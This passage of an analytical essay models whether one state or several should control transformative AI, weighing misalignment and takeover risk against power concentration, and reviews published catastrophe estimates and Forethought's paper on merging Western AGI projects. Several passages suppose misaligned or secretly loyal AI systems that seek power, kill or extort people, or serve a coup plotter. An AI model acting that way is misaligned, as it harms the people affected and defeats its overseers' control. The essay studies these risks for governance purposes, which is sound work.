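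The probability that the state is benevolent doesn't affect which arrangement is better when b* is above 1 or below 0. If R × V is greater than G, b* is above 1, and shared control is better even if the state is certain to be benevolent. With the other inputs unchanged, this happens when R is above 1.43. If R × V is less than T, b* is below 0, and sole control is better even if the state is certain to be abusive. In the invented case, this requires an S_S below 0.12, or below 0.49 if T is raised to 0.4. If T is negative, meaning that tyranny is worse than extinction, b* can't fall below 0 as long as shared control has any positive value, so sole control can be better only if the state is likely enough to be benevolent.

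### A risk that both arrangements share

Suppose nobody knows how to align superintelligence, and trying to build it has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, no matter who tries. If the invented survival chances don't already include this risk, adding it halves both of them, so R stays at 0.88 and b* stays at 0.58.

An alignment risk that reduces both survival chances in the same proportion does not change which arrangement has the higher expected welfare, so a very high risk of doom is not in itself an argument for either one. It does make the choice less important, because the gap in expected welfare shrinks. If *b* is 0.5, shared control is ahead by about 0.06 without the extra risk and by 0.03 with it.

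This result is easy to misapply because it requires the chances of *survival* to shrink in the same proportion. Suppose competition doubles the risk of alignment failure and all other risks are equal. If the risk is 10 per cent for one state and 20 per cent for several, R is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and b* is 0.58. If the risk is 40 per cent for one state and 80 per cent for several, R is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33, and b* is only 0.15. Pessimists therefore have a strong reason to prefer sole control if they think racing multiplies the danger, but not if they think the problem is equally hard for everybody.

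If an alignment failure is worth something other than 0, but is worth the same and equally likely under both arrangements, b* stays the same because the failure adds the same amount to the expected welfare of each. A difference in value between the arrangements shifts b*. Suppose an alignment failure is worth 0 under sole control but 0.2 under shared control, because other states' AI protects some of the survivors. A 10 per cent risk of failure under both arrangements then raises b* from 0.58 to 0.60, and a 50 per cent risk raises it to 0.84.

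Alignment can also affect how rulers behave. Interviewed in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson lists the fear that AI might be secretly misaligned among the obstacles a plotter would face. Better alignment would remove that obstacle. Suppose it cut the common risk from 50 to 10 per cent but also lowered *b* from 0.65 to 0.50, because rulers could now count on perfectly obedient soldiers. The state's *b* would then fall below the threshold b\*, which would still be 0.58.

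### Published estimates of catastrophe

Most published probabilities are about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. They differ in their definition of catastrophe, the period covered, and the conditions assumed.

| Whose estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | none given | median 5%, mean 16% |
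| AI researchers, December 2024 | extinction or extreme disempowerment | not reported | median 10%, middle half 1% to 25% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026, if AI progress is slow | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | by 2100 | median 2% |
| The same panel, if progress is rapid | the same | by 2100 | median 10% |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | extinction | within ten years | over 10% |
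| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | extinction | none given | about 50% |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI, September 2026 | extinction | within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The 2023 figures are for one of several wordings of the question, which 1,321 of the 2,778 researchers answered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports them alongside answers from people who attended a talk at Harvard, whose mean before the talk was 50.5 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend and answered a slightly different question more than two years later, so the gap may reflect who responded as much as a change in opinion.

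The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich refused to take part in the 2023 survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted, and that some told respondents to assume machines would outperform humans at everything. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's progress, and that rewording a question can change the answers substantially.

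The 2024 figures come second-hand from Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, which concludes that the field can't agree on anything. A quarter of the researchers gave a probability of 1 per cent or less, and a quarter gave 25 per cent or more.

The panel's forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) use the clearest definition, but it doesn't match S because it includes disasters from which humanity would probably recover. It also doesn't distinguish between AI that escapes control and AI that people use to kill.

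The individual estimates are even harder to compare. Williams's is conditional on governments doing nothing, and Irving's has no stated time limit. Hubinger's comes from the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The other two come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which gives Williams's figure only as reported in the press.

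Even a perfect survey of this kind would mostly measure the part of the risk that cancels. Suppose, generously, that competition between states caused the whole difference between the panel's slow and rapid scenarios. Sharing control would then raise the risk fivefold, from 2 to 10 per cent, but the chance of survival would fall only from 98 to 90 per cent. R would be 0.90/0.98, or 0.92, and b* would be 0.60, compared with 0.67 if sharing added no risk.

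### Published estimates of dictatorship

Few people have estimated the probability of AI-enabled dictatorship. In the AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, which he called "very made up" and about the same as his figure for AI takeover. He arrived at it by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40 per cent chance each, which multiply to 16 per cent. He also wondered during the interview whether the figure should be higher, because a company's leaders, and not only a president, could attempt a coup. In Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he gives about 10 per cent over 30 years, compared with perhaps 2 per cent from existing political trends without AI.

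Davidson's figure is for a coup in one country, whether or not that country controls the world, and a government can exploit foreigners without a coup, so we can't conclude from it that *b* is 0.9. He thinks an America that avoided a coup would be unlikely to seize everything for itself, because many of its factions value trade and like other democracies, and its companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down. This is a reason for a higher *b*, but a government might abolish competing companies on its way to sole control.

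If AI progress is rapid, the median expert on the panel also sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. This is relevant but indirect evidence about whether a particular state could be trusted with sole control of transformative AI, since the forecast isn't broken down by country.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over several rounds. They put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from the centralisation of power above 10 per cent, even with pragmatic safeguards. But according to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the study, a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. That threshold is low enough that the experts gave all 24 risks a more than 5 per cent chance of reaching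 it.

There is no empirical estimate of R, *b*, G, T or V. The surveys don't measure R because they don't compare one controlling state with several. The historical evidence about *b* and T comes only from governments that had neighbours and needed workers. G and V are values of worlds that have never existed. Any precise figure for b* therefore rests mostly on judgement.

### One Western project or several

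Hadshar and Davidson make that judgement in their paper on merging Western AGI projects. Although the paper isn't about sole control by a state, they have to weigh the same dangers against each other.

Forethought doubts that merging Western AI projects would bring much benefit by ending the race between companies, because teams inside a single project can race too, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because companies have reasons to scrutinise rivals' systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

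The race with China could be a reason for or against a merged project. Pooling all the computing power might speed up the United States early on and lengthen its lead, giving it more time to pause when AI became dangerous. But a merged project might be bureaucratic and less inventive, China might centralise in response or blockade Taiwan, and a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it awkward to stop.

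The effect on theft is similarly unclear, but Hadshar and Davidson think the American government could protect several projects well enough if it chose to.

Forethought is most confident that merging rival AI projects into one would concentrate power. Rival developers have the expertise to expose a secret loyalty in someone else's AI, and a merger would remove them. It would also remove the pressure to sell the best systems widely and cheaply, and tie the project closely to the government, partly because a president can deal more closely with one project than with several. A single project could have checks and balances written into its rules, but Forethought notes that these would be policies, which are easier to abandon than something a company has to do to survive. However, if merging slowed the United States so much that China kept up, power in the world would be less concentrated.

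They lean against centralising because it would concentrate power, but they are much surer that nobody should be confident it would be good. They also list ways they might be wrong, such as regulation of separate companies failing or China not speeding up. Most importantly, the risk of AI takeover or the spread of world-ending weapons might outweigh their arguments about power. They doubt it, but they haven't modelled the trade-off, and they put the risk of doom from misalignment below 10 per cent, which is lower than many people's estimates.

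If misalignment is equally likely with one project or several, the risk favours neither option, however high it is. Some readers objected that the whole argument depends on assuming a low probability of misalignment, because who controls an AI matters only if somebody does. Their objection works only if centralising also reduces that probability.

One commenter on Forethought's paper treats each new AGI as a draw from an urn that contains aligned and misaligned systems, so more projects mean more draws. The commenter argues that one misaligned system could be enough to cause disaster, because killing or extorting people is much easier than protecting them, and having an aligned AI three months earlier doesn't help much. A more careful process would make few draws, inspect each one, and use the aligned systems to improve the odds before drawing again.

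One of the paper's authors answered that a single responsible laboratory might make the others safe, by sharing a method of alignment or by showing experimentally that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power. The author preferred five projects, two of which had solved alignment, to one project with a 40% chance of solving it. The commenter agreed that a shared solution would probably change a lot, but doubted that a company would give it to its competitors. The author eventually moved partway towards the commenter's view, expecting responsible projects to prevail for the next few years but perhaps not once AI could design world-ending weapons.

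The table shows how this disagreement affects the answer if there are three projects and their systems fail independently. It gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe with three projects divided by the chance with one.

| Chance that a project's AI is misaligned | One bad system is enough for catastrophe | All three must be bad |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 1.39 |

If the takeover risk is 3 per cent, it barely matters whether one bad system is enough for a takeover or all of them must be bad, and concentration of power can reasonably decide the question, but at 30 per cent the difference matters a great deal. If the invented values of G, T and V also applied to projects, b* would then be 0.27 if one bad system is enough and 0.97 if all three must be bad. The critics are therefore right that Hadshar and Davidson's argument depends heavily on a low takeover risk. But a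 higher risk strengthens the case for centralising only for people who think one bad system is enough, and weakens it for those who think all of them must be bad.

Davidson has since qualified the verdict slightly, saying in the AXRP interview that a centralised project designed specifically to prevent coups could be safer than the status quo, because so little constrains the companies now. He would still prefer several regulated projects, and he thinks two may provide much of the benefit of having several. Two companies that trained their AI separately could check each other's systems for secret loyalties, and a military robot could run on one company's AI while the other's could shut it down.

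### What the main positions have to assume

The formula can also give the threshold for R at a given *b*. With the invented values of G, T and V, someone who puts *b* at 0.4 should prefer sole control only if R is below 0.66, while someone who puts *b* at 0.9 should prefer it as long as R is below 1.30. Many disagreements about who should control AI could come from different estimates of either *b* or R, and people who argue about one may actually disagree about the other.

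The case for having a democracy win the race and then keep the peace requires a fairly high *b* that holds for foreigners and lasts. It also requires that the attempt be likely to succeed without a disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this last assumption because they expect rivals to sabotage any such attempt, though they could still believe that the United States would rule the world well. They prefer a balance of powers maintained by the threat of sabotage. For that balance to last, the risk of war and misuse must be low every year for a very long time.

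People who mainly fear concentrated power have to assume a low *b*, a very low T, or both. *AI centralization and the one ring* sets out their worries about a single project that gets to AGI first. It is deliberately one-sided, but it concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards, which implies that R might be well below 1. Somebody with this view can still favour shared control at a lower R if T is low enough. At T = −1 and a *b* of 0.5, sole control is worth 0 even when everyone survives, so shared control is better at any R above 0.

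Supporters of a joint project, such as MacAskill, who proposes a coalition of democracies, assume that states can have most of the safety of a single developer without handing power to one government. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wants something similar on a larger scale, with hardware that lets states verify each other's compliance and a democratic process to choose the values of superintelligent systems. According to Rodriguez, Kokotajlo expects AI takeover and extinction by default and gives humanity roughly a 25 to 30 per cent chance of the better future. Kokotajlo can therefore assign a high V to well-run shared control while expecting the world not to get it.

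Others reject both arrangements for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a worldwide halt, and cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and Dario Amodei's of 10 to 25 per cent. The cancellation result helps to explain this position. A risk common to sole and shared control drops out of the choice between them, but still matters when choosing whether to go ahead or wait. If a halt eliminated a 20 per cent risk, it would be worthwhile as long as the delay reduced the value of the future by less than a fifth. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey described by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, want to slow or stop frontier development. A worldwide halt needs every relevant government to take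 part, so its supporters are relying on states to cooperate before any of them has the AI that would make cooperation easier to enforce.

### Averaging over the possibilities

Bostrom describes choosing a governance model for AGI as a choice between imperfect options. Governments will have to choose before anyone knows the facts the decision depends on. The standard approach is to give each possibility a probability and average welfare across the possibilities, weighted by those probabilities.

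Averaging R across theories of AI risk can give the wrong answer. Suppose two theories seem equally plausible. On the first, both arrangements have a 90 per cent chance of survival, so R is 1. On the second, sole control has a 20 per cent chance and shared control 10 per cent, so R is 0.5. The average of the two ratios is 0.75, which gives a b* of 0.47. But the average survival chances are 55 per cent under sole control and 50 per cent under shared control, so the correct R is 0.91 and the correct b* is 0.60. If *b* is 0.5, averaging the ratios would favour sole control when the correct calculation favours sharing. The more pessimistic theory should have less influence on R than its plausibility suggests, because if it is true, most of the value is lost under either arrangement.

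Unlikely but extremely bad outcomes can also change the averages substantially. If there is a 10 per cent chance that an abusive regime would be worth −10, because it would cause suffering on a vast scale, and a 90 per cent chance that it would be worth the usual 0.1, T averages −0.91 and b* rises to 0.80. Nobody knows whether the right figure is −10 or −1,000, or whether the value of shared control should be lowered in a similar way because states might carry out terrible threats. For anyone who takes such outcomes seriously, the assumptions made about them will determine the answer.

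### Avoiding the worst case

This is one reason to distrust averaging when the probabilities are little better than guesses. An alternative is to compare each arrangement's worst case. Suppose S_U is 0.85, but nobody knows whether the state can be trusted (*b* is 0.9 or 0.2) or whether sharing is safe (S_S is 0.8 or 0.4). The other values are the same as in the invented case.

| What turns out to be true | Welfare under sole control | Welfare under shared control |
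|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy state, safe sharing | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Trustworthy state, dangerous sharing | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Untrustworthy state, safe sharing | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Untrustworthy state, dangerous sharing | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Average, if all four are equally likely | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Sole control has the higher average welfare, but its worst result is 0.24, compared with 0.28 for shared control, so a rule of avoiding the worst case favours sharing. Minimising the largest possible regret favours sole control, because choosing it could lose up to 0.32 compared with the alternative, while choosing shared control could lose up to 0.49.

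A small change in the assumptions can reverse the worst-case rule's recommendation. If S_S under dangerous sharing were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the worst result under shared control would be 0.21 and the rule would favour sole control. The recommendation also depends on which outcomes are considered. Either arrangement could end in extinction, so if extinction is the worst outcome considered, the rule ranks them equally. If tyranny can be worse than extinction, the rule favours the arrangement whose worst possible tyranny is milder, regardless of how likely that tyranny is.

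### Keeping options open

States that share control can later merge their programmes or hand power to one government, but if a state with sole control turns out badly, nobody else can take the power back. Sharing therefore has some extra value, as long as there is something to learn in the meantime.

Suppose *b* is 0.7 and the other values are those of the invented case. Sole control now is worth 0.62, which is more than permanent sharing is worth. But states could instead share control for ten years at an extra 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, learn whether the leading state would govern benevolently, and hand it control only if it would. Waiting in this way is worth 0.71, and it would be better than sole control now as long as the extra risk was below about 18 per cent. If the states learned nothing in the ten years, waiting would be worth only 0.59.

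The hopeful figure probably overstates the benefit. A government that wanted sole control would have strong reason to behave well until it gained that control, so ten years of good behavior would be weaker evidence than they seemed. Other states might refuse to hand over power even to a government with good intentions. The balance of powers also may not last ten years, in which case the choice would no longer be available.

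Measures that help under either arrangement are easier to find. Forethought recommends reliable checks for secret loyalties and research on better security. It thinks the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement is much bigger than the average difference between having one project and having several. If there has to be one project, it could be confined to the basic training and safety testing of models, leaving companies to adapt and sell them. If there are several, any attempt to train a much more capable system could require approval from a central body. Governments could also make the leading project sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model, to stop it getting too far ahead.

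These proposals are for projects, but states could adopt versions of most of them. Checks for secret loyalties would raise *b* for a state that might gain sole control, and V for states that share it. Selling weights is less clearly good, because it helps to preserve a balance but also creates more places to steal the weights from. Forethought notes that a well-run single project and well-regulated competition both need a competent American government, so a country that can't manage one may not be able to manage the other.

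80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* calls the problem one of the most pressing in the world but advises most people only to keep it in mind for now, because badly executed plans could backfire. Someone who helps a trusted government get ahead in AI to stop a tyrant may end up giving that lead to a later government that is less trustworthy.
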